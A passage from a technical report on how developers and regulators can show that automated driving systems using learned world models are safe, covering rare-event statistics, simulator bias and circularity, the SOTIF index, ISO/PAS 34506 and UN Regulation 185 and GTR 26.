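A distance test gives a limit on the overall rate of events but no indication of how many kinds of trigger remain undiscovered. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, addresses that question. Suppose that analysts have sorted $n$ events by type (here $n$ counts events, not kilometres) and that $f_1$ types have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next event is of a new type is about

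$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Any one of the $n$ events could have come last, and it would then have been new only if no other event in the collection was of the same type. This is true of $f_1$ of the events, so the chance that the next event is new is about $f_1/n$. If 120 of 1,000 events are the only ones of their type, that chance is about 12%.

Developers can turn this into a rate. If the 1,000 events happened over 10 million kilometres, new types appear about once every 83,000 kilometres. Even if the developers corrected every known type perfectly, events of unknown types would continue at that rate. If one event in 200 injured somebody, as in the braking example, these unknown types alone would cause six times the tolerable number of injuries.

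The estimate requires a system that stays the same while events accumulate. If developers correct each trigger as soon as they find it, it will not recur, so most types would appear only once and the estimate would be far too high. The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. Abrecht and colleagues observe that a "case" can be anything from a driving situation to a small change in an image. If analysts group all pedestrians who step out from behind a vehicle into one type, few types will occur only once. If they also distinguish events by the brightness of each coat and the colour of each vehicle, nearly every event may be unique, and the estimate approaches 100%. For a world model, the types should correspond to distinct weaknesses of the network, but analysts do not know what those weaknesses are.

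*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to define a fixed number of categories and sort recorded highway scenes into them by the positions and speeds of the vehicles. The researchers then add an imaginary category with a chosen probability and simulate how many scenes they would have to draw before every category, including the imaginary one, had appeared. This is the *coupon collector's problem*, named after the task of completing a set of coupons from random draws. More categories can describe the traffic in finer detail, but observing all of them requires more data.

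If a hypothetical category has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a collection of about 30,000 scenes has a 95% chance of including it at least once. The same collection can still miss most of the rarer categories. For example, 10,000 categories with a probability of one in a million each would together make up 1% of traffic, but the collection would contain only about 300 of them. The Good-Turing estimate would reveal this gap because it uses the number of categories seen exactly once, and nearly all of those 300 would appear in only one scene. Roßberg and colleagues' network would not reveal it, because it assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, however poor the match.

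### Why rare triggers keep appearing

The chance of encountering a new type of event falls at a rate that depends on how probability is spread over the types. With a limited number of equally common types, testers soon see them all. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, each rare type hardly ever occurs, but there are so many of them that together they make up a substantial share of all events.

A standard model of such a tail gives the $k$-th most common type a probability proportional to $k^{-s}$, with $s$ greater than 1. The chance that the next event is of a new type then falls roughly as $n^{-(1 - 1/s)}$, where $n$ is the number of events seen so far. With a smaller $s$, the tail is heavier and the chance falls more slowly. The following illustration assumes that the chance is 12% after 1,000 events in every case.

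| Events so far | About 470 equally common types | Tail with $s = 2$ | Tail with $s = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 10,000 | Less than one in a billion | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 0.4% | 3.0% |

In the last column, observing a thousand times as many events reduces the chance by only a factor of four. After a million events, about 30,000 types would have occurred exactly once. Many equally rare types remain after each new one is found, so the list keeps growing, and correcting the types on it removes little of the remaining risk.

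Nobody has measured $s$ for the triggers of a driving world model. Abrecht and colleagues expect the conditions relevant to a neural network to have a long and possibly heavy tail. They add that rare cases are not always difficult, so a heavy tail of scenes need not produce an equally heavy tail of failures. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events are heavy-tailed, finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios could cost more than a developer can afford, even if the car handles every known hazard well. By plotting the share of new types against the number of events, developers could at least see whether that share is falling quickly or hardly at all.

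### Whether evidence survives retraining

The distances so far apply to one version of the software. Retraining can make it fail in scenarios that the old version handled, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero. A fleet that covers 10 million kilometres a month would need two and a half years to validate a single version at $10^{-8}$ per kilometre, and most developers would want to retrain long before then.

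The standard lets developers reduce the required distance by using knowledge from similar systems and earlier vehicle programmes. A Bayesian analysis would include the old kilometres in the prior, perhaps with less weight than new ones. If each old kilometre counted half, 300 million of them would replace 150 million new ones. But Betschinske and colleagues caution that even small software changes can shift a system's behaviour considerably, and they know of no standard method for choosing the weight. A retrained world model's similarity to an earlier system is therefore a weak justification for reducing the required distance.

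Replaying old recordings through the new version is more convincing. Betschinske and colleagues describe it as common industry practice, which can save a new round of driving if the replay is itself validated and only the software has changed. If a manufacturer moves a camera, the old images no longer match what the car would see. For two versions on the same hardware, the rates satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}} \le r_{\text{old}} + r_{\text{broken}},$$

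where $r_{\text{broken}}$ is the rate of events that the new version causes and the old one avoided. If the old version drove 300 million kilometres without an event and a replay of all of them reveals no broken case, the new version's rate is below $2 \times 10^{-8}$ with a confidence of at least 90%. The limit is twice as high and the confidence lower, but nobody had to drive another kilometre.

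Developers cannot always tell from a recording whether the new version would fail in a case the old one handled. If both versions choose the same trajectory, the recording shows the outcome, but if they differ, it shows only what followed from the old version's choice. A simulator or an expert must then work out what would have happened. If the versions differ once every 1,000 kilometres, developers have 300,000 such moments to judge. Judging only those moments would still be far less work than repeating the whole test.

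### Similar scenes and shared mistakes

The zero-event formula treats events as independent, but a network tends to repeat its mistakes. If it fails to detect a child on one street at dusk, it will probably do so again on the next pass. Every car in a fleet also runs the same model, so a low sun on one evening could cause the same mistake in hundreds of cars within minutes.

The parked-van example shows how much dependence between encounters can matter. The illustrative limit was one wrong ranking in 2,000 encounters, and about 6,000 independent encounters without a wrong ranking were enough to show that the system met it. Suppose the testers instead stage the 6,000 encounters on 300 streets, with 20 on each. They can model the dependence between encounters on the same street with a *beta-binomial* model, which Betschinske and colleagues mention for sensors with related errors. Each street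 has its own failure probability, and a higher correlation means that the failures are concentrated on fewer streets.

| Correlation between encounters on one street | Chance that a car exactly at the limit passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 86% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 encounters on a street provide less evidence than four independent ones, and the test no longer separates acceptable cars from unacceptable ones. Staging one encounter on each of 6,000 streets would remove this dependence, but not any dependence on the child's coat. The developers cannot measure the correlation from a test without failures, because measuring it requires checking whether failures cluster. They have to assume a value or estimate it from an earlier version that failed more often.

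### What a low rate leaves out

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and an event rate covers only the probability. A car with fewer than one event per 100 million kilometres also has fewer than one fatal event over that distance. But a test without events doesn't show how severe later events would be, and all of them could be fatal.

Putze and colleagues therefore extend their inequality with a factor for each level of severity, so that developers can set separate limits. They also criticise clause 6 for reducing severity to a yes-or-no question when developers decide which hazards to pursue. Separate limits can be hard to verify, however, because a limit of $10^{-9}$ deaths per kilometre would require 3 billion kilometres of driving without a death.

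A misprediction can affect the severity of collisions as well as their frequency. In the parked-van example, the car brakes as soon as the pedestrian appears and hits them at about 28 km/h. If the world model continued to predict a clear road after the pedestrian became visible, as Vista often did in the test with the dummy, the planner might not brake at all. The car would then hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h, with twice the energy. Each collision counts as one event, so a retrained model could have fewer events than its predecessor but cause more harm.

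### The SOTIF index

In September 2025, Wang Hong of Tsinghua University presented a different approach, the *SOTIF index*, to the UN's working party on automated vehicles. The index is a score with levels from 1.0 to 4.0, and regulators would raise the required level step by step, as they did with vehicle emission standards. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025), the factors in the score include recognizing the ODD's boundaries, responding to perception risks and handling disturbances. The working party noted the idea of gradual levels "with interest".

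Tsinghua University's *SOTIF Index-Based Driving Safety Evaluation Method for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also reports that the team has completed 100 categories of test scenarios for level 1.0, covering how the system switches on, drives and switches off. Testers put a real vehicle in a laboratory that simulates weather, roads and traffic. The team developed the framework with more than 80 Chinese organisations. China has continued to submit research, including a paper on "SOTIF entropy", a way to quantify risk while the car is driving, which GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists for March 2026.

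The two accounts differ on what the index measures. Both include the credibility of the validation for unknown unsafe scenarios, but for known ones the session report refers to their "completeness" and Tsinghua to their "conversion rate". The conversion rate is presumably the share of known hazardous scenarios that the developers have made safe. If they have corrected 95 of 100, it is 95%, however many others remain unknown. Completeness would be the share of all hazardous scenarios that the developers know, so calculating it requires an estimate of how many are unknown.

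Laboratory tests are less informative about safety than about emissions. A car with a combustion engine emits pollutants on every kilometre, so a short test yields a usable measurement. A car with one hazardous event per 100 million kilometres will almost certainly show none in a laboratory. If the 100 test categories were a random sample of all categories and a car passed every one, the testers could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 3% of the rest. That figure doesn't apply to fixed categories, because they are not a random sample and manufacturers who know them can train their world models on similar scenes.

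The index could still be useful as a minimum standard, because it would let regulators compare cars on the same tests and exclude those that handle known dangers badly. But neither account links a level to a rate of injuries, so a car at level 4.0 might still have an unacceptable residual risk. To show whether the risk is acceptable, the score would have to include road evidence for the version of the model on sale, such as the distance driven without an event and the share of events that are still of a new type.

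## Testing a driving system inside a world model

Road testing is slow when hazardous events are rare, so developers also look for them in generated worlds. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026) reports that Baidu drives each new version of its robotaxi software more than 700,000 kilometres with a safety operator, and that the version carries passengers only if nothing dangerous happens. By the zero-event formula, a test without dangerous events shows with 95% confidence that they occur less than once every 234,000 kilometres. Showing that they occur less than once every 100 million kilometres would take more than 400 times as much driving.

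Crashes are rare, and particular kinds of crash are rarer still. Automotive World gives US figures of one crash per 535,000 miles, with trees involved in 0.064% of crashes, or one collision with a tree in about 840 million miles. In a generated world, engineers can stage such a crash whenever they want and repeat it at another speed or in different light.

Engineers have replayed recorded drives in simulators for over a decade, but the other road users in a replay follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. In Gasgoo's example, an update makes a car change lanes a second earlier. The recorded drivers don't adjust as real ones would, which invalidates the test. A world model can generate both the other drivers' response to the new manoeuvre and the matching camera images. Used this way, it serves as a *virtual test environment*, meaning simulation software that produces safety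 evidence.

If a driving system crashes in a generated world, developers can restage the situation with dummies on a closed track. If the system fails there too, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, even if the generated world was unrealistic. An estimate of residual risk under clause 11 can't be checked this way, so the world model's errors carry over into the result.

### From a recorded drive to a score

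A test usually starts from a *seed scene*, such as a few seconds of real driving. One simulation published by Waymo (2026) follows a recorded event, then switches to generated camera images and laser scans while the car evades a vehicle going the wrong way. Waymo's model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a scene.

Engineers then edit the scene. Waymo describes three controls: the car's own actions, the layout (roads, traffic signals and other road users), and written prompts for conditions such as weather and time of day. To test the parked-van scenario, engineers could take a recording of the car passing the van without incident at noon, change the light to dusk with a prompt, and use the layout to place a child behind the van. They need the layout control because a model that works only from camera images has no information about anyone hidden behind the van, and would show a child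 emerging only by chance.

*Apollo World* (2026), by Baidu's world-model team, describes a loop in which every road user is an agent with its own goal. At each step, one network predicts the agents' next movements from their past movements, the map and the tested car's latest action. It selects each movement from a set of 2,048 short motions, with a separate set for each category of road user, such as vehicles or pedestrians. A second network generates the camera images and laser scans that the car would record. The driving system uses these to choose its next action, and the loop repeats for either one encounter or a complete trip.

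Other systems divide the work differently:

| System | What moves the other road users |
|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Engineers can set their behaviour through the layout |
| GAIA-4, from the British company Wayve | The recording, or optional agents that react to the car |
| OmniDreams, from NVIDIA | A separate traffic simulator |
| *BirdDreams*, from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST | The network that generates the video |
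| *Apollo World* | A network for traffic, with a conventional planner as a fallback |

The last step is to score the run for collisions, near misses and departures from the road. A program can do this if the simulator tracks every agent's position, as Baidu's does. If the simulator produces only video, a person or another network has to judge what happened, and any mistakes they make add to the simulator's.

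One run per scenario is not enough. In an example from *BirdDreams*, the same starting image and the same path for the tested car led to a collision with one random seed and no collision with another. The result of a test is therefore a collision rate over many runs.

Long runs are harder to trust than short ones. *HelloWorld* (2026) connects a generative world model to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, and notes that both gradually depart from the recorded trajectory. The driving model makes decisions from generated images, while the world model continues from its own earlier output. If the simulated car crashes after a minute, engineers have to work out which model went wrong first.

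### What the developers have measured

Waymo shows its model generating a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, but publishes no measurements of how closely the results match reality. The model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained the model further to convert what it learned into laser scans for Waymo's own sensors. The model can therefore generate situations that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, but Waymo has no real scans of those situations to compare with the generated ones.

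Wayve designed GAIA-3 to evaluate driving systems. It has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and can create dangerous variations of a scene or show the same scene through another vehicle's cameras. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the rate of rejected synthetic tests fell fivefold and that early studies found simulated test results to match real driving results closely, but it gives no figure for this match. Fewer rejections presumably mean fewer visibly faulty videos, but a video that wrongly shows an empty space behind a van would not look faulty.

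BirdDreams, from NVIDIA and KAIST, generates a camera video together with a simple overhead plan of the road and traffic. On clips from NVIDIA's public dataset, the path visible in the generated video was on average 3.83 metres from the correct one, compared with 5.88 metres for a similar model without the plan. That error is still large for testing whether a car passes a van safely.

The team also asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos in which the tested car departed from its recorded path. The participants found the other vehicles' behaviour more realistic in BirdDreams in 57% of the 375 comparisons and in the rival model in 24%. They saw no clear difference in the rest. They also marked the faults in whichever video they liked less:

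| Fault marked, as a share of all comparisons | BirdDreams | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion | 9% | 27% |
| Unnatural driving | 6% | 24% |
| No appropriate reaction | 11% | 19% |

These figures understate how often the faults occur, because participants marked faults only in the video they rejected. When BirdDreams lost a comparison, they marked a missing reaction nearly half the time, compared with a third of the time when the rival lost. This is a weakness, because reactions are the main reason to use such a simulator instead of a replay. The participants judged only vehicles, and the study did not compare the generated outcomes with outcomes on the road.

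### How an optimistic simulator distorts the result

Suppose that a driving system would really collide in a share $p$ of the test scenarios. The simulator reproduces a share $s$ of these collisions and invents a collision in a share $f$ of the scenarios that would really end safely. The collision rate it reports is then

$$R = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

With $p$ = 1%, $s$ = 50% and $f$ = 0.1%, the result is 0.5% + 0.099%, or about 0.6%. The system looks much safer than it is. Solving the equation for $p$ gives a correction:

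$$p = \frac{R - f}{s - f}.$$

Here this is 0.499% divided by 49.9%, which restores the true 1%.

One cause of a low $s$ is the survivorship bias described earlier, and the design of the simulated traffic may be another. In training, *Apollo World* penalises agents heavily for colliding and less heavily for coming too close to each other. While the simulation runs, it also checks each predicted movement for collisions and can replace one that fails with a movement from the conventional planner. This prevents absurd traffic, but real people sometimes walk into the path of cars. A simulated pedestrian who always avoided cars would make the tested system look better than it is. Developers can switch off the fallback planner, though the effect of the training penalties would remain.

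The same simulator can also make a system look too dangerous. This table keeps $s$ at 50% and $f$ at 0.1%:

| True collision rate | Reported rate | Share of reported collisions that are invented |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.60% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 0.105% | 95% |

The simulator understates the risk when the true collision rate is above about 0.2% and overstates it below that. For a good driving system, nearly all the reported collisions are false. Developers searching for unknown scenarios can tolerate this if they have time to check each reported collision. In a million runs at a true rate of 0.01%, they would have to check about 1,050 reported collisions to find 50 real ones.

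At such low rates, small errors in $f$ make the correction unreliable. In the last row, the correction gives the right answer of 0.01% if the developers know that $f$ is exactly 0.1%. If they believe $f$ is 0.09%, the corrected rate is 0.03%, three times the true rate, and if they believe it is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring $f$ to within 10% would take roughly 384,000 simulations of drives that really ended safely.

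Both $s$ and $f$ also vary between scenes. The retrained Wisconsin model, which reproduced 86% of real collisions, generated false collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the accident collection but in at most 1% of routine clips. If it were used to test a system with a true collision rate of 1%, the simulated collision rate would be about 8.8% on scenes like the uneventful accident-collection clips and less than 2% on scenes like the routine clips.

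### Collisions that nobody has seen

Developers measure $s$ by simulating real collisions from shortly before impact and counting how many end in a collision again. If the simulator reproduces 50 of 100 real collisions, the 95% interval for $s$ is about 40% to 60%. The corrected rate in the first example would then be between 0.83% and 1.25%. This uncertainty is manageable, and more recordings would reduce it.

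Developers cannot measure $s$ for scenarios that nobody has seen, because they have no collisions from them to simulate. They can only assume that $s$ is the same as for known scenarios, which probably overestimates it, because a learned simulator tends to be weakest where its training data are sparse. Suppose that half of a system's collisions are of known kinds, for which $s$ is 80%, and half are of unknown kinds, for which it is 5%. If the true collision rate is 1%, the simulated rate is 0.52%. Correcting this with the measured 80% gives 0.53%, which is little more than the 0.5% from known kinds and so leaves out most of the risk from unknown scenarios that clause 11 addresses.

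The value of $s$ can also differ between driving systems. Suppose version A collides in 1% of scenarios and version B in 1.5%, but B drives in a way unfamiliar to the simulator, so $s$ is 80% for A and 40% for B. The simulated collision rates are 0.90% for A and 0.70% for B, so the developers release B, the more dangerous version. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a controller may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulation.

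### When the tester and the tested system share data

The common-mode failure described earlier can also occur when the simulator and the driving system learned from the same recordings, for instance recordings with hardly any children at dusk.

Suppose the developers measure $s$ as 50% on accidents involving human drivers, but these shared gaps make it only 10% for their own system's collisions. At a true rate of 1%, the simulator gives 0.2%, and the corrected rate is still 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. The developers can measure the right value of $s$ only from collisions involving the tested system, which they hope will be rare.

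Several current designs link the driving system to the world model. *GAIA-2* (2025) can generate scenes from the internal features of a proprietary driving model. If Wayve tested that driving model in scenes made from its own features, anything the features left out could also be missing from the test. NVIDIA uses OmniDreams as a simulator for its Alpamayo driving model and, in preliminary work, has also turned OmniDreams itself into a driving system. Testing that system in OmniDreams would be the clearest case of circularity, because the driving system and the simulator would start from the same weights.

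Training and testing a system in the same simulator creates a further problem. *Apollo World* presents its generated worlds as useful for both. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cautions that a policy optimised inside a world model may learn to exploit the model's errors. For example, if vehicles on a collision course sometimes vanish, as a van did in one of Vista's videos, a policy could learn that it is safe to keep driving. It would then score well in that simulator but perform badly on the road.

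Developers can reduce the overlap by keeping some cities out of the driving system's training data and using them to train the simulator, or by repeating important tests in a simulator from another supplier. Neither measure guarantees independence. Two companies may start from the same pretrained video model, and both may have few recorded crashes because crashes are rare everywhere.

### Comparisons with reality

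Direct comparisons between learned driving simulators and real vehicles are scarce, and the agreement reported for GAIA-3 is given without numbers. A convincing comparison would need many versions of a driving system. With only six versions, a correlation of 0.9 between simulator and road results would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.99, by a standard calculation.

A simulator can rank versions of a driving system correctly and still get their collision rates wrong. If it reproduced half of each version's collisions, it would rank the versions perfectly but understate the risk of each by half. Training data give some reason to expect missed collisions. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), for example, a group of 12,000 public clips that includes vehicle collisions makes up about 0.1% of the pre-training samples, and the final training stage does not use it.

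*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests whether a planner makes the same decisions from simulated images as from real ones. The endpoints of its four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. This is good evidence that the simulated images work for the planner in ordinary scenes, but aggregate figures like these can hide wrong decisions in the few frames where somebody steps into the road. The other road users in the simulation follow their recorded paths, so the test does not show whether generated traffic reacts realistically.

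Robotics offers more data, though most of these comparisons use a conventional simulator in place of reality. They show errors in both directions:

- *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated robots' success, especially for weaker versions of a policy. This made the versions look more alike than they were.
- *DreamTrue* (2026) fitted a line to its baseline model's results, $y = 0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true success rate and $y$ the simulated one. Translated into the terms used above, the baseline reproduced about 91% of failures and invented almost none. Most of its errors were grasps that failed but appeared to succeed.
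- *PrimeSim* (2026) compared eight policies from 300 starting positions each. A reference world model underrated the three best by 12 to 18 percentage points. For the best, which really succeeded 85% of the time, it must have turned at least a fifth of the successes into failures.

PrimeSim's own world model ranked all eight robot policies correctly, and its estimates of their failure rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to choose between policies that fail 15% to 71% of the time. In the parked-van example, the limit is one wrong ranking in 2,000 encounters, or 0.05%, so an error of 2.8 points would be more than 50 times the limit.

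*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, which runs both familiar and deliberately different policies in the world model and in reality, then compares their success rates as well as their ranking. It also proposes optimising a policy inside the model and testing it in reality or a trusted simulator, to check whether the policy has learned to exploit the model's errors. Developers could do this for the parked van on a closed track, using a cautious version of the planner, a fast one and one trained in the simulator, though the comparison would still cover only the scenarios they thought to stage.

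### Qualifying a virtual test environment

ISO/PAS 34506:2026 is the first international method for judging whether a virtual test environment is trustworthy, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. Siddartha Khastgir of WMG at the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work, and Transport Canada funded the underlying research. Manufacturers can use the method to support the evidence of credible testing that UN rules require.

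The specification qualifies a simulation environment at three levels: its performance, its development process, and its use in testing. The table is this report's own application of these levels to the problems described above.

| Level | Typical question for a hand-written simulator | Additional question for a learned one |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does the simulated car stop in the same distance as the real one? | How many real collisions does it reproduce, and how many does it invent, in each part of the ODD? |
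| Development process | Who specified, reviewed and tested the code? | Which recordings did it learn from, and did the tested system learn from them too? |
| Usage | Do the tests stay within the speeds and conditions that engineers checked? | Does a prompt, an edit or a new driving system take it outside them? |

Performance is the hardest level for a learned simulator, because good results at noon and at night do not guarantee good results at dusk. Each retraining can also change its performance. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the successor to the model on which Waymo built its simulator. If Waymo moved to the new model, evidence gathered with the old one would no longer be enough.

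The other two levels may be more useful in the short term. Nobody can measure $s$ for unseen scenarios, but an assessor can check from records whether the simulator and the driving system share training data, pretrained weights or an encoder. A learned simulator could also be qualified for only some uses. One that produces many false collisions might qualify for finding scenarios that developers then confirm on a track, but not for estimating the collision rate under clause 11.

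The first edition probably does not go this far. Highways News reports that Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which contributed to the specification, welcomed it but hoped it would develop to cover "the latest advances in simulation methods". Wayve sells driving software and develops generative simulators, so it has a commercial interest in such an extension, but the remark also suggests that current coverage is incomplete. According to Zenzic's *DriveSafeSim*, Wayve and WMG are working on a UK-funded framework for assessing a simulator's fidelity across the ODD and the vehicle's behaviour. James reports that the project will examine the use of models such as GAIA-3 in safety evaluation. Its results would be more convincing if they included failures from real vehicles that were not in the training data of either the simulator or the driving system.

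## What regulators require and the gaps they have found

ISO standards are voluntary, but regulators can demand similar evidence before they allow a car to drive itself. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). Both apply to an *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task.

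### Two regulations under two treaties

The two regulations have similar requirements but become law in different ways. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a vote at the World Forum formally establishes a global technical regulation. Each member then starts its own process for adopting all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it cannot.

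Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation should take effect around the end of January 2027, but it will not bind countries that have objected. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote.

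Under mutual recognition, if one authority accepts a weak argument about hidden pedestrians, the manufacturer can use the approval in other countries too. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked in January whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to those that receive an approval. The UK's representative answered that it applied only to the authority that grants one. The receiving authority may therefore have nobody who could spot the weak argument.

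### What a developer has to show

Under both regulations, a manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, a set of audited processes for managing safety throughout the life of the ADS. It also needs a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence comes from virtual, track and real-world tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), and the test environments must meet credibility criteria. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on their safety.

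Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum that the regulations rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This suits the SOTIF approach, because no fixed set of tests can include scenarios that nobody has thought of. The work products of ISO 21448 could supply much of the safety case. The following table, which is original to this report, applies the three main requirements to the parked-van example.

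| Requirement | Possible evidence for the parked van | Difficulty with a learned world model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Records of who checks the data for children at dusk and who can stop a release | A sound process can still produce a model with a new weakness |
| Safety case | An argument that leads from the collision limit to at most one wrong ranking in 2,000 encounters | Retraining can invalidate the evidence |
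| Credible test environments | Staged encounters in simulation and on a track, with a comparison of the results | Nobody can measure how well the simulator reproduces kinds of collision that have never happened |

### A careful driver as the benchmark

The level of safety the manufacturer has to prove is less clear. The draft of GTR 26 that NHTSA published for comment in January 2026 required an ADS to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and stated that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, quotes both provisions and objects to them, although it supported adoption of the regulation. In its view, the first lacks objective criteria and the second is unachievable. It would prefer to build on the principle of absence of unreasonable risk, which is also in the draft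 and is the basis of ISO 21448.

The Alliance is right that testing cannot prove the absence of collisions, because a test without a collision only sets an upper limit on the collision rate. The word "cause" is also a problem in the parked-van example, because the manufacturer could argue that the pedestrian caused the collision by stepping out, while an investigator could blame the car for passing the van at 40 km/h. Comparing the car with a careful driver is more useful here, because it means asking whether such a driver would have slowed down.

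Proposed guidance on the regulations largely lets manufacturers decide how to compare an automated driving system with a careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept and does not presume that any one method of comparison is better than the others. Manufacturers may use a simulated reference driver, a list of expected behaviours, data on real drivers or a combination of these, as long as they explain their choice.

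That choice can decide whether a car meets the benchmark. If one manufacturer's reference driver reacts only once the pedestrian is visible, the parked-van collision counts as unavoidable and the car passes. The same car would fail under a second manufacturer's list of behaviours if that list includes slowing down beside parked vehicles. An authority that wants to test anticipation would have to challenge the first manufacturer's choice of method.

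### How much testing is enough

The Alliance also complains that the draft has no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer cannot tell when it may stop testing. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of a paragraph on testing the ADS's fallback response. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the proposal encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios but drops earlier references to statistical methods for judging sample size.

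A justification without statistics can be persuasive but wrong. For example, if an authority staged ten encounters with a child at dusk to confirm the manufacturer's results, a planner that fails in 1 encounter in 20 would have a 60% chance of passing all ten.

The draft uses the term "behavioral competency", which Nolte and colleagues also propose as a link between vehicle-level requirements and AI components. The Alliance objects that the draft does not define what counts as passing. A numerical criterion is possible for some abilities, such as the illustrative limit on wrong rankings for hidden pedestrians. Showing that a system meets that limit would require staging thousands of encounters, and the cost may be one reason regulators have avoided such numbers.

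The Alliance's remaining complaint is that the draft's rules on simulation are too prescriptive, in some cases covering the qualifications of individual staff. This complaint is partly justified for a hand-written simulator, because engineers can compare its stopping distances directly with a real car's. Authorities have more reason to ask for a learned simulator's development records, because these, unlike staff qualifications, can show whether it shares training data with the driving system. ISO/PAS 34506, the new method for qualifying virtual test environments, could help authorities decide which records to request.

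The full guidance document covers simulation credibility, the structure of safety cases, and confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as adding no new obligations, so it can suggest how to justify a sample size but cannot require a particular method. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). One proposed passage would list China's national standards on functional safety and SOTIF as references for assessing a manufacturer's safety policy.

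### Gaps that regulators have listed

Governments were already proposing corrections when their experts met in Sydney in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK reported that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. A manufacturer could therefore have a duty that no authority checks. The UK asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it or remove it. The European Commission separately listed how to test safety cases and generate evidence among the subjects that need more work.

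The Commission also proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan is particularly relevant to learned models because a faulty update could cause the same misprediction in every car. Restoring the previous version would remove the new fault but also bring back every fault the update had corrected. A useful plan would compare those risks in advance, or specify where the cars must stop driving themselves until the developers have a better version.

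Another UK paper considers approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, as authorities do with some lighting and tyres. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several manufacturers without repeating the whole assessment. The paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Both problems would affect a world model. A vehicle manufacturer might not learn which accidents were in the training data, and a camera mounted higher than on the supplier's test car could change the model's predictions. The paper suggests still validating the system in the vehicle, which would address the change in camera position but would not give the manufacturer the missing information.

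### Do end-to-end systems need their own rules?

In Sydney, Japan raised the broader question of end-to-end systems, which use one AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decision. In its paper, Japan credited these systems with flexible responses to traffic and lower costs, because they depend less on high-definition maps. It was also concerned that, because the systems are black boxes, people have limited insight into their decisions, may be unable to reproduce them, and may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then discussing possible requirements, and only then considering amendments.

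Japan later summarised the views of governments and industry on five topics: explainability and root-cause analysis, safety assurance and unknown scenarios, training data and retraining, the applicability of existing rules, and other matters such as technology neutrality. GlobalAutoRegs reports the common views that Regulation 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems, that explainability and root-cause analysis are important, and that end-to-end systems should not be a special case. It reports no common view on unknown scenarios or retraining, the two topics hardest to settle for a learned world model.

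Keeping the rules neutral makes sense because a pedestrian behind a van needs the same protection whether the planner is hand-written or learned. Special rules would also require a legal definition of "end-to-end", which would be hard to write. WoTE, for example, has separate networks for proposing trajectories, predicting their outcomes and scoring them, so a manufacturer could argue for either classification. A safety case can accommodate any of these designs.

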